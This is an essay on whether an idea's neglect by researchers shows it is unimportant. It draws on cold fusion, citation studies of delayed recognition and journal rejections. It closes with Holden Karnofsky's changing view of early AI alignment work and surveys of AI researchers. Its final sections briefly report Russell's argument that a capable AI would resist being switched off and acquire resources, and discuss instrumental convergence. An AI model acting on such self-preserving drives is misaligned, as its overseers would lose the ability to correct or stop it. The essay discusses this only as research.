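In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a glass cell at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, and its deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, had collected inside a palladium electrode. The cell seemed to give off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. If they were right, the world might have a cheap and almost unlimited source of energy.

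Laboratories around the world tried to repeat Fleischmann and Pons's experiment, and most saw nothing unusual. Physicists also had a strong theoretical objection. When deuterium nuclei fuse in the normal way, about half of the reactions release a neutron, so one watt of fusion heat would come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill people working beside the cell. Fleischmann and Pons were in good health, so either the heat did not come from fusion or it came from a kind of fusion nobody had observed. By the end of the year, a panel advising the US Department of Energy had found no convincing evidence for a new source of energy, and most researchers had left the field.

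A few researchers kept working on cold fusion. In the 1990s, Michael McKubre and his colleagues at the research institute SRI International reported excess heat only when they packed the palladium with hydrogen beyond a certain threshold, which was difficult to maintain. Supporters could therefore say that the failed experiments had never reached the right conditions. Since hardly any mainstream scientists still worked on cold fusion, the lack of positive results after 1989 added little to the original evidence against it.

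Google spent about $10 million on a new examination of cold fusion. Curtis Berlinguette of the University of British Columbia and scientists from several other institutions tested whether researchers had given up on it too soon. Their report in *Nature*, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), describes no evidence of the effect. They did learn more about metals that hold large amounts of hydrogen, and argued that this area still offered interesting science. Discover Magazine's *What Is Cold Fusion?* quotes them as saying that scepticism remained justified, but that the relevant conditions needed further investigation before anyone could rule the phenomenon out entirely.

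In 2025 Berlinguette's group reported a different kind of experiment, again in *Nature*. The University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) describes a bench-top particle accelerator connected to an electrochemical cell. The accelerator fired deuterium ions into a palladium target, where they fused with deuterium already inside. Switching on the cell pushed more deuterium into the metal and raised the fusion rate by an average of 15%, Nature Asia reports. The machine produced about a billionth of a watt from fusion for 15 watts of input.

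This was real fusion, but the accelerator caused it by firing the nuclei at high energy, so it does not support the claim that electrochemistry alone can produce watts of heat. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) describes the process as unlikely to lead to a new source of energy. The science writer Philip Ball thinks the team was vindicated in its more modest expectation that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying even if cold fusion was impossible. Other physicists have continued in this direction. Feldman's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* (2026) describes an experiment suggesting that the surrounding material affects how deuterium fuses.

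The name "cold fusion" now covers more than one research agenda. Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) describes a thriving programme that uses exotic atoms and has no prospect of solving the energy crisis. A count of all papers on "cold fusion" would mix such work with attempts to rescue the 1989 claim.

Hardly anyone doubted that cheap fusion would be important. Researchers left cold fusion because they thought it would not work, so its small share reflects a judgement about its promise.

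### Telling the cases apart

The causes of the small shares differ, and so does what the critics had actually refuted.

| Agenda | Main cause of the small share | What critics had shown | What later changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Missing tools | Networks with one layer cannot do some simple tasks | Graphics chips and large sets of labelled data |
| Continental drift | Professional habit, helped by doubts about the mechanism | The forces that Wegener proposed were too weak | Magnetic surveys of the sea floor |
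| Bacterial cause of ulcers | Professional habit and unsuitable samples | Two suspected bacteria failed to replicate as causes | Endoscopes, better stains and trials of antibiotics |
| Polywater | Failed tests | The samples were impure | Nothing |
| Cold fusion | Failed tests | Most laboratories found no excess heat, and the neutrons were missing | Nothing that supports the 1989 claim |

For the three agendas that became central, critics had good evidence against one version of an idea, and their fields then neglected the other versions too. Minsky and Papert's theorem did not cover networks with several layers, Jeffreys's calculation did not apply to Holmes's currents, and Rosenow's failure with streptococci was not evidence about a species that nobody had yet grown. Critics of polywater, by contrast, refuted its central claim.

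That difference alone can't settle a case, because supporters can always propose another version, as McKubre did with his threshold. It helps to ask what happened as experiments improved. Polywater disappeared when chemists cleaned their tubes, and the excess heat did not appear when the Google-funded team looked for it carefully. The link between bacteria and ulcers became stronger as the trials got better, and neural networks improved as researchers gave them more layers and data. An outsider could have followed these trends in published results, although for neural networks and drift the most informative results came late.

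All three successful agendas also grew quickly once the evidence was clear. Computer-vision researchers adopted neural networks within a few years of the 2012 contest, and earth scientists accepted plate tectonics within about five years of confirming the magnetic stripes. This supports premise 3 of the argument from small share, that researchers who notice an important agenda will work on it. Premise 2, that they would have noticed such an agenda, was false for decades, mostly because the necessary chips, surveys or samples did not exist or few people used them.

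The tools for those agendas came largely from video game makers, the US Navy, and engineers who wanted to send light along glass fibres, all of whom had other purposes. In 1950, gastroenterologists had no comfortable way to take fresh samples from patients' stomachs, so their lack of interest in stomach bacteria was weak evidence that the bacteria were harmless. In 1989, by contrast, many laboratories already had the palladium, heavy water and instruments needed to test cold fusion, so their decision to drop it within months was strong evidence against it.

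## How often a neglected idea turns out to matter

Experts once dismissed neural networks and continental drift, as supporters of a small agenda often point out. These examples don't show how many other dismissed ideas failed.

Imagine 1,000 small agendas, of which 10 eventually become central to their fields. Someone who studies only the successes will find that all of them began small. Someone who follows all 1,000 from the start will find that 99% never succeeded:

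P(once small | became central) = 10/10 = 100%

P(became central | small) = 10/1,000 = 1%

Treating the first figure as the second is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that survived long enough to be noticed. Historians write books about the 10 successes, while most of the 990 failures leave little trace. The same 10 success stories would exist whether 90 other agendas had failed (a 10% chance of success) or 99,990 had (a 0.01% chance). The stories do show that a field can be wrong for decades, so the chance isn't zero.

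### Papers that nobody cited for years

Nobody has a complete list of small agendas and what became of them. But databases record the citations to millions of papers, so researchers can take all the papers from one year, including the failures, and count how many were recognized late.

Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, searched about 20 million articles for ones that went almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly became popular. Of roughly a million articles published in 1988, he found 48 (about 1 in 21,000) that averaged no more than one citation a year for ten years and then collected more than 20 in the next four. Another 311 averaged between one and two citations a year before a similar rise. By his formula, doubling the number of citations required in those four years makes such papers about 97 times rarer.

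Van Raan divided by all papers, but an outsider wants to know what happens to the ignored ones. Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs (2003), in *Better late than never?*, followed about 450,000 papers from 1980 until 2000. A quarter of all the papers collected more than 15 citations, but only 0.3% of those with no citations in their first five years did. Five years without a citation therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 110 against reaching that level:

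(99.7 ÷ 0.3) ÷ (75 ÷ 25) ≈ 111

This is far stronger than the ratio of about 3 from the American disease figures. But it compares early attention with later attention, and early attention can cause later attention because researchers find many papers through other papers' references.

Glänzel and colleagues also looked for papers with hardly any citations in their first three years that later collected at least 50, and at least ten times the usual number for their journal. They found 60, or 1.3 per 10,000 papers. *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (Glänzel and Garfield, 2004) calls such cases rare exceptions on the basis of this rate. One of the 60 explained why the semiconductor gallium nitride gives off yellow light. It had only two citations until 1992, when the subject was becoming popular, and from 1996 it received 20 to 30 a year.

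Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, came to a different conclusion after studying 22 million papers. They call delayed recognition "far from exceptional". Their measure avoids a fixed cutoff for how long a paper must go unnoticed:

1. Draw a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year.
2. For each year up to the peak, subtract the actual citations from the line's value.
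3. Divide each difference by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none, and add up the results.

A paper that gets no citations until its tenth year, when it peaks at eight, scores 36. That is enough to put it in the top 1%, although eight citations in a year is little recognition. Ke and colleagues found that scores vary continuously, with no natural cutoff, so the disagreement about whether late recognition is rare is largely about how much recognition should count.

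Some late rises could also be luck. Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, points out that if citations arrive at random, a few papers will suddenly become popular. Luck can't easily explain the extreme cases, though. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, the highest score was 30, whereas a real paper from 1951 scored 1,722.

About 80% of the 1,000 papers with the most delayed recognition received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Researchers in a paper's own field may therefore be right that it matters little there, but still miss its importance to other fields.

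Even so, early neglect is usually a sign that an idea matters little. Van Raan told Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, that most unnoticed articles will stay unnoticed "simply because they are not interesting".

### Whether unusual work takes longer

A small agenda with unusual ideas may have a better chance than these averages suggest. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, tested this on research articles from 2001. They counted a paper as novel if its references paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant subjects.

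Wang and colleagues' 2016 summary of the work covers about a million articles, of which only 11% made any new combination. For the most novel 1% of papers in each field, the odds of becoming one of the field's top 1% most-cited papers were 40% higher than for comparable ordinary papers. Their citation counts also varied 15% more, so they were riskier. They were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited in the first three years, and more likely from the fourth year onwards. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show an advantage.

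If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming a top paper, a novel paper with 40% higher odds still has only about a 1.4% chance. So novelty is a weak reason to expect a paper to succeed, though it is a good reason to wait longer before judging it.

The kind of novelty also matters. Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, mapped how scientific concepts appeared together in 34 million papers from 1900 to 2020. They looked for papers that directly connected two concepts previously linked only through a chain of others. The new link closes the chain into a ring around an unexplored gap. In 1994, for example, Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a small route-finding problem. Earlier papers had linked DNA to such problems only through a chain of DNA sequencing, image processing and logic circuits.

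Fewer than 1% of papers opened a gap of this kind. Their odds of reaching the top 1% were 57% higher than those of papers with no new pair of concepts. Papers that introduced a new pair without opening a gap had no significant advantage. They had more citations than the gap-opening papers after five years, but fewer after twenty.

### Manuscripts that journals turned away

Journals also decide which ideas get attention, and their rejections show how well experts recognise important work before anyone has cited it. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004, of which 808 were eventually published. Papers that editors and reviewers had rated higher generally received more citations. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without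 peer review.

The rejection of all 14 top papers is some evidence that editors struggle to spot the very best work, but not strong evidence, because the journals rejected almost everything. Statsguy's blog post *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?* calculates that journals accepting 6.2% of manuscripts at random would have had about a 40% chance of rejecting all 14. The 14 were by definition among the 808 manuscripts that were eventually published, so it is fairer to use the acceptance rate for that group, about 7.7%, which lowers the chance to about a third. If the editors had been twice as likely to accept a future top paper as an average one, they would still have had about a 10% chance of rejecting all 14.

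The editors may not have been trying to predict citations either. One of the three journals was *The BMJ*. Its executive editor wrote in *Peer review and gatekeeping* (Bloom, 2014) that the journal's research editors look for broad interest and effects on clinical practice.

A much larger study, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (Paine and Fox, 2018), gives a more favourable picture. It used authors' reports of where they had submitted 10,580 ecology papers before publication. Journals were less than half as likely to reject a future high-impact paper as an ordinary one. The likelihood ratio against high impact was about 4 for a rejection before review and 2.4 for one after it. Among rejected manuscripts that moved to a less prominent journal, only 3.8% were cited more than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them.

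That 3.8% could understate the rate of mistakes, since a paper in a less prominent journal tends to get fewer citations whatever its quality. The survey also has survivorship bias, because Paine and Fox contacted only people who had eventually published and so missed authors who gave up after being rejected.

### New work in a crowded field

In a large field, good new work may have trouble getting noticed because there is so much else to read. Chu and Evans (2021) tested this in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, using 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected that overloaded readers would fall back on famous papers, and that new ideas, if they arrived too quickly, would interfere with one another before any could spread.

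| Papers the field publishes in a year | 1,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| New papers that tend to displace the work they build on | 49% | 13% |
| Typical time for a successful paper to join the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | under 1 year |

The last row covers only papers that reached the top, and papers in larger fields were less likely ever to get there. In the largest fields, the papers that succeeded did so almost at once. This suggests that papers there had mostly stopped rising by the slow route, in which a few readers cite a paper and their own readers then find it. If so, important new agendas would stay small more often in very large fields, so a small share is weaker evidence of unimportance there than in a small field.

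A large field's list of famous papers might also be stable because the field found something good. In their supplementary information, Chu and Evans describe how a young field might try many approaches, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it. They still see an effect of size after accounting for the passage of time, but they can't rule out other causes.

### What the counts miss

All these studies measure success by citations, which are themselves a form of attention. They can show how often researchers come to notice work they once ignored, but they count an important paper that nobody ever notices as a failure. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 small agendas become central, and that another 20 would have mattered just as much if anyone had pursued them. The chance that a small agenda is important would then be 3%, but only 1% would succeed, and nobody could count the other 2%.

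Citations can also make well-known work look neglected. One of the fifteen most delayed papers in Ke and colleagues' ranking is the 1935 article in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete. Ke and colleagues date its awakening to 1994, but Niels Bohr published a reply in 1935 and physicists argued about the article for decades. Another is Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis. Ke and colleagues date its awakening to 2002, but scientists had been using the method long before then, usually without citing Pearson.

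The rate for single papers also differs from the rate for agendas, which contain many papers. If 48 papers in a million win late recognition, an agenda of 100 papers has about a 1 in 200 chance of containing at least one of them, assuming papers gain recognition independently. If all the papers in an agenda gain recognition together or not at all, the chance is only about 1 in 21,000. The true chance is probably between these figures. Ke and colleagues found that the most delayed physics papers fall into a few topics, and that papers on the same topic have very similar citation histories. Van Raan's most extreme case was a 1986 paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory that combines gravity with a proposed symmetry between particles. It had no citations until Joseph Polchinski, a string theorist, cited it in 1995. Van Raan remarks that the whole subject had been asleep in a sense, so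 counting one paper understates what physicists had neglected.

These counts leave out unpublished ideas. Siler and colleagues could not trace about 200 of the 1,008 medical manuscripts to a published paper, and many ideas never reach a manuscript. A project dropped for lack of funding leaves no citation record. Most such ideas may have been bad, but we can't determine that from these studies.

### Which agendas to compare it with

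To estimate from past cases how likely an agenda is to matter, one has to choose a reference class, the group of cases that counts as similar. One could divide the 1,000 imaginary agendas by what an outsider could see while they were still small.

| What an outsider could see | Agendas | Became central | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers tested the main idea and it failed | 300 | 1 | 0.3% |
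| Nobody had seriously tested it | 600 | 5 | 0.8% |
| Early results were promising, but a necessary tool was missing | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| All small agendas | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

The hidden-corrosion agenda has suggestive laboratory samples but no way to examine standing bridges cheaply, so its supporters would put it in the 4% group. It has also had ten years of funding without producing a usable method, so a critic could instead compare it with other agendas that have the same record.

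A narrower class fits the agenda better but contains fewer cases. Suppose a historian finds only five past agendas that questioned a field's main measuring instrument, and one of them became central. The observed rate is 20%, but so few cases say little about the true rate. A standard formula for the uncertainty gives a range from 4% to 62%. (Edwin Wilson published it in 1927, in another of the fifteen most delayed papers.)

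People can also choose a class to get the answer they want. Someone who compares an agenda with neural networks and continental drift has picked cases by their outcome, which brings survivorship bias back. A better method is to define the class by features visible at the time, then look for every case that fits, including obscure ones. For example, "ideas that lacked a tool" is a fair class only if it includes ideas that still failed after the tool arrived.

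A reasonable method is to start with the rate for a broad class and adjust it for specific evidence, such as a failed test. But if 0.3% is already the rate for agendas that failed a test, the failed test is no reason to lower it further.

### Acting on a 1% chance

Even a 1% chance of success can justify some people's work if the stakes are large, so the choice of reference class can decide whether an agenda deserves funding. At $200,000 a year each, the twenty corrosion researchers cost $40 million over ten years. Suppose success would be worth $10 billion in timely repairs and avoided collapses. A 1% chance of success then gives an expected benefit of $100 million, well above the cost, but a 0.3% chance gives only $30 million, and the work isn't worth funding under these assumptions.

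A funder who accepts the 1% estimate can pay for the agenda and still expect it to fail. The calculation doesn't justify moving most of the field to the agenda, because each additional researcher usually adds less than the one before.

Even neglected ideas that are worth funding usually fail. A funder who backs 100 agendas, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 37% chance of seeing none succeed. A long run of failures is therefore weak evidence that the funder chose badly, although a funder with poor judgement would see one too.

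This reasoning becomes unreliable when the probability is tiny and the claimed stakes are enormous. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a benefit worth $100 million trillion also has an expected value of $100 million. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises a huge reward in return for the victim's wallet. However unlikely the victim thinks the promise is, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

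Even very small risks can be worth taking seriously. If each of a million bridges has a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing this year, an engineer should expect about one collapse. Engineers can check that figure against records of collapses, and researchers could check a 1% estimate for small agendas with a better historical survey. There is no comparable way to check a one-in-a-trillion chance that a research agenda will transform the world. The work might also have an equally tiny chance of causing a disaster of the same size, which would cancel the expected benefit.

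Ranking many agendas by probability times stakes makes this worse, because the agendas with the most exaggerated estimates tend to rank highest. Mistaking a 1% chance for 2% only doubles an agenda's expected value, but guesses about one-in-a-trillion chances can easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. If the true chance is one in a quadrillion, the $100 million bet is worth only $100,000, and a funder could not determine which figure is right from any record of past agendas.

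## How the argument was used against early alignment work

When people asked Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell to support early research on AI alignment, they argued that the Singularity Institute's goal was so important that even a minute chance of success would make the institute the best charity to fund. The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a small non-profit built around Eliezer Yudkowsky's ideas. Karnofsky rejected the argument as a form of Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky and other prominent people at the institute also rejected it, because they thought the chance was not tiny.

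Karnofsky's main reason for doubt was that hardly any experts had endorsed the institute's work.

### Inferring objections from silence

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written in 2016, Karnofsky says he first heard about the risks of advanced AI in 2007 and accepted much of the case. Extremely powerful AI seemed possible in principle to him, and he saw no particular reason why its goals would match human values. He also thought the issue deserved more serious attention than it was getting.

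But he felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas, and he treated its lack of impressive endorsements as "the most important data point about it". He inferred that strong arguments against its work probably existed, though he didn't know what they were. Many people he talked to found the ideas wacky or silly, and he took this as a further sign that there were such arguments.

He later explained that this inference rested on an assumption that the more important a topic is, the more likely it is that some community has deep expertise in it and the credentials to prove it. The institute didn't seem to be that community, so he concluded that the real experts were somewhere else. If they weren't endorsing the institute's arguments, the easiest explanation was that they had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to engage.

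This is a version of the argument from small share that counts endorsements instead of researchers. It relies on the same premise, that competent people would have noticed an important problem. Unlike the usual version, it also predicts that anyone who found the right experts and asked them would hear strong objections.

In 2011 Karnofsky began looking for the missing objection himself. He discussed the institute at length with Jaan Tallinn, one of its supporters, and GiveWell (2011) published the exchange. It includes one endorsement from a specialist. Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky.

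Karnofsky distinguished AI systems that act as "agents" from those that serve as "tools", and thought the institute had overlooked tools. None of the supporters he spoke to had a good answer to this objection, while his friends in technical fields often found the idea intuitive. He came to believe that this objection might explain the experts' absence.

### The critique of 2012

In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. The institute hoped to develop a theory for building "Friendly" AI, meaning an extremely powerful system whose goals are in harmony with what people want. Karnofsky made three objections to the plan:

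- **Danger.** He thought such a system would be very likely to cause a catastrophe even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory behind it. He put the chance above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and correct them.
- **Tools.** Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky believed that nearly all software worked like Google Maps, that advanced AI could too, and that this would be much safer.
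- **Relevance.** The plan seemed to need a sudden jump to general AI. If specialised AI changed the world first, theories written beforehand might be useless. He put the chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out irrelevant or unimportant above 90%.

None of these objections depends on how many experts agreed with the institute, and neither do most of his criticisms of the organisation. He found its public arguments vague. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but they had few achievements to support this and had passed up chances to test themselves. They spent most of their time on things other than research. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, 22% of its budget for the year.

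Karnofsky's list also included the institute's lack of impressive endorsements. He thought claims with such enormous implications ought to have attracted better support if the institute had argued for them well. He gave little weight to its two best-known backers, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, because he had seen no statement from either man agreeing with its specific views.

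Karnofsky called reducing the risk of human extinction a relatively promising cause, so he did not conclude that the subject was unimportant. He suggested that donors who cared about the cause put money aside for other organisations to use later.

### What the institute conceded

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since November 2011, answered in July 2012 with *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012). He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it had been badly run, and that it lacked impressive endorsements. He said it lacked endorsements because, as far as he knew, it hadn't tried very hard to get any.

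He had already given an example in a comment on Karnofsky's critique. When he took over the institute and phoned its advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. If the institute rarely approached even its own advisers, a lack of endorsements from other experts is weak evidence that those experts had objections.

Muehlhauser still defended the plan itself. He agreed that Friendly AI was very difficult, but thought that not trying would be worse. He argued that tools could also go wrong in hidden ways, so making them safe would require the same specialists. Since agents are more powerful, someone would want to build one. If six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. He also denied that the case for the work depended on a sudden jump to general AI.

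His reply quotes Yudkowsky's list of people who had thought about advanced AI, with what each considered the obvious way to make it safe. Kurzweil favoured merging people with AI. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber favoured AI that values a certain kind of complexity. Several others had called the institute silly for pursuing Friendly AI because they thought the solution was obvious, but each had a different solution in mind. Nobody on the list had settled on Karnofsky's tools.

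Yudkowsky gave the list to explain why the institute had never discussed tools, but it is also evidence against Karnofsky's guess. If one decisive objection had kept experts away, those who had written about the subject should have agreed more about what it was.

### What Karnofsky heard from AI researchers

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's topics, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious. These colleagues did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks.

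In January 2014 he and his colleagues began a brief investigation of the subject and talked to a few AI researchers. By June he was asking whether people were inactive because they had good reason to believe no action was needed, or even though action might well help, and he guessed the second.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that year, gave Karnofsky a better test. He thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful, and he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it got a great deal of positive attention. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who co-wrote the field's best-known textbook, agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Friends in the field told him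 that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

An invented example shows why this mattered so much. Suppose someone is 80% sure that experts hold strong objections to an idea. A widely discussed book then presents the idea to the experts, and none of them raises a strong objection. If the chance of hearing none is 15% when such objections exist and 90% when they don't, the person should now be only 40% sure that they exist.

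After a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015, he concluded from everything he heard that his guess about strong hidden objections had been false, though the open letter that followed was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

Other things also changed his mind. Progress in deep learning and in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might be unable to see how an AI system reaches its decisions. MIRI had become better run, and he thought more highly of the effective altruism community than before.

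Karnofsky's new explanation for the experts' absence was that no academic field could count as "the locus of relevant expertise" on these risks. The risks combine technical and social questions, have little to do with any recognisable near-term problem, and don't naturally belong to any branch of computer science. Successful machine learning researchers had not necessarily had the time or inclination to think about them. In Sanford Goldberg's terms for news, Karnofsky had relied on coverage that did not exist. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) writes that he was very surprised that such a potentially important issue had received so little attention.

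His evidence has weaknesses. He had once felt unqualified to judge the institute's arguments, but his test required him to judge whether the replies to Bostrom were any good. A conference on AI safety probably attracts researchers who already take the subject seriously. He had also come to know more people who were worried about AI, and shared a house with one, though he thinks this influenced him relatively little.

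### How far he thinks he was mistaken

By 2016 Karnofsky was helping to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and he described the risks of advanced AI as an outstanding opportunity for donors. He is also now less likely to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence that an argument is wrong, and he needs less proof before concluding that experts have ignored an idea rather than rejected it. He is more willing to investigate ideas that sound strange, but he still won't bet on an idea he hasn't investigated thoroughly.

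At the end of the Open Philanthropy document, he asks how mistaken he had been. He counts it as a mistake if he should have changed his mind sooner and easily could have, or if he held his old views out of stubbornness, bad logic or a wish to avoid people of low status. He knows no good way to find out, but he doesn't feel that this was the case. He had talked at length with the idea's defenders and understood their basic logic, and he thinks new evidence changed his mind.

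He doesn't claim his earlier views were the best available, since others had educated themselves better with similar effort and had rationally disagreed with him. But he wouldn't necessarily call someone unreasonable for still holding those views, and he thinks his current ones could be just as flawed or worse.

This seems fair as a judgement of his reasoning, but perhaps too kind about how he gathered evidence. From 2007 his view implied that AI researchers could give strong objections if asked. Asking ten of them whether they had read the institute's arguments and what was wrong with those arguments might have taken a few weeks. In his defence, GiveWell was then evaluating charities in areas such as international aid, and he was mostly looking into AI in his own time.

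### Etzioni's survey of senior researchers

Other critics cited what AI researchers said rather than their silence. After Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates voiced fears about AI, Ramez Naam pointed out in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) that none of them was an AI researcher. He quoted people who were, including Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who argued that the popular fear confuses intelligence with autonomy. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded by listing prominent researchers who did take extreme risks seriously. Each list shows that some experts held a view but cannot show how common it was.

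Surveys can provide better evidence than an agenda's share of the field. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Bostrom used the results in *Superintelligence*. Etzioni thought they were misleading and organised his own survey.

AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 the professional association AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey to 193 of its Fellows, who are chosen for major contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. The question used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied.

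| Answer | Share of replies | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni reported this in *MIT Technology Review* in September, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon.

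Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, replied with Stuart Russell, who had taken part in the survey. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they pointed out that the survey had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried. Bostrom also thought the dates in his own surveys were probably too early. Dafoe and Russell argued that, by Etzioni's logic, people should ignore any catastrophic effect of climate change more than 25 years away.

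One group in the earlier survey was the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

Dafoe and Russell also recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about the future of his own field, but like the story of continental drift, it doesn't show how often this happens.

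In a response published with their article, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he still maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data and that his survey had provided some. His data do bear on urgency, because someone who expects superintelligence in a hundred years has less reason to work on its dangers today than someone who expects it in fifteen. But the survey's longest option covered both 26 years and 500, and whether 26 years is a long time depends on how long the research would take.

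### Important, but less valuable to work on

A larger survey that year, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), asked about importance and priority separately. It went to all 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording of the questions. Some respondents read a short argument by Russell that an AI system pursuing an objective will often push anything the objective leaves out to an extreme, including things people may care about. Like King Midas, people would get exactly what they asked for instead of what they wanted. Russell also argued that a capable enough system would try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve its objective.

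About 70% of respondents said this argument points at an important problem, but only 5% placed the problem among the most important in the field. The survey then asked how valuable it was to work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI.

| Value of working on it today | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much less than other problems | 22% |
| Less | 41% |
| About the same | 28% |
| More | 7% |
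| Much more | 1.4% |

So 63% thought work on other problems was more valuable. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them must have considered the problem important but less valuable to work on at the time.

Few AI researchers worked on alignment in 2016. Most of the field preferred to work on something else for the time being, but an outsider would have been wrong to infer that most saw no important problem. Nobody could tell which of these views researchers held just by counting how many worked on alignment, and only the view that there was no important problem is about strategic importance.

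Respondents were also more worried than the small number of alignment researchers might suggest. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. Forty-eight percent thought society should give more priority to AI safety research, while 12% wanted less. But the survey used a broad definition of safety research that included public policy and work on making AI systems easier to interpret, so someone could want more of it without supporting anything the Singularity Institute had done.

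Grace and colleagues did not mention the survey's subject in their invitation, so people with strong views on AI risk had no special reason to take part. But the answers suggest that many respondents had not thought deeply about the future of AI. Respondents asked for the chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 20 years gave a median answer of 10%. Others, asked about machines taking over every human occupation in the same period, gave a median of 0.01%, although the two events are nearly the same. Answers that depend so heavily on wording are poor evidence about AI, but they fit Karnofsky's conclusion that the field did not contain the relevant expertise.

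In the survey, 74 respondents also answered a question about what people who worry about AI misunderstand. Only 13 gave the most common answer, that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress. Others mentioned the influence of fiction, exaggerated ideas of what AI could already do, or a mistaken belief that AI would be in conflict with people. As with Yudkowsky's list, there is little sign that experts shared one decisive objection.

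### Whether sceptical experts knew the arguments

If researchers dismissed alignment without knowing its main ideas, their dismissal would be weak evidence against it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with experience in AI how well they knew several concepts. About two thirds were academics and about a tenth worked on AI safety.

One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, which Russell's argument relies on. It is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of the concept or knew only its name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the proportion who had heard of it. For scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors),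 58% knew at most the name.

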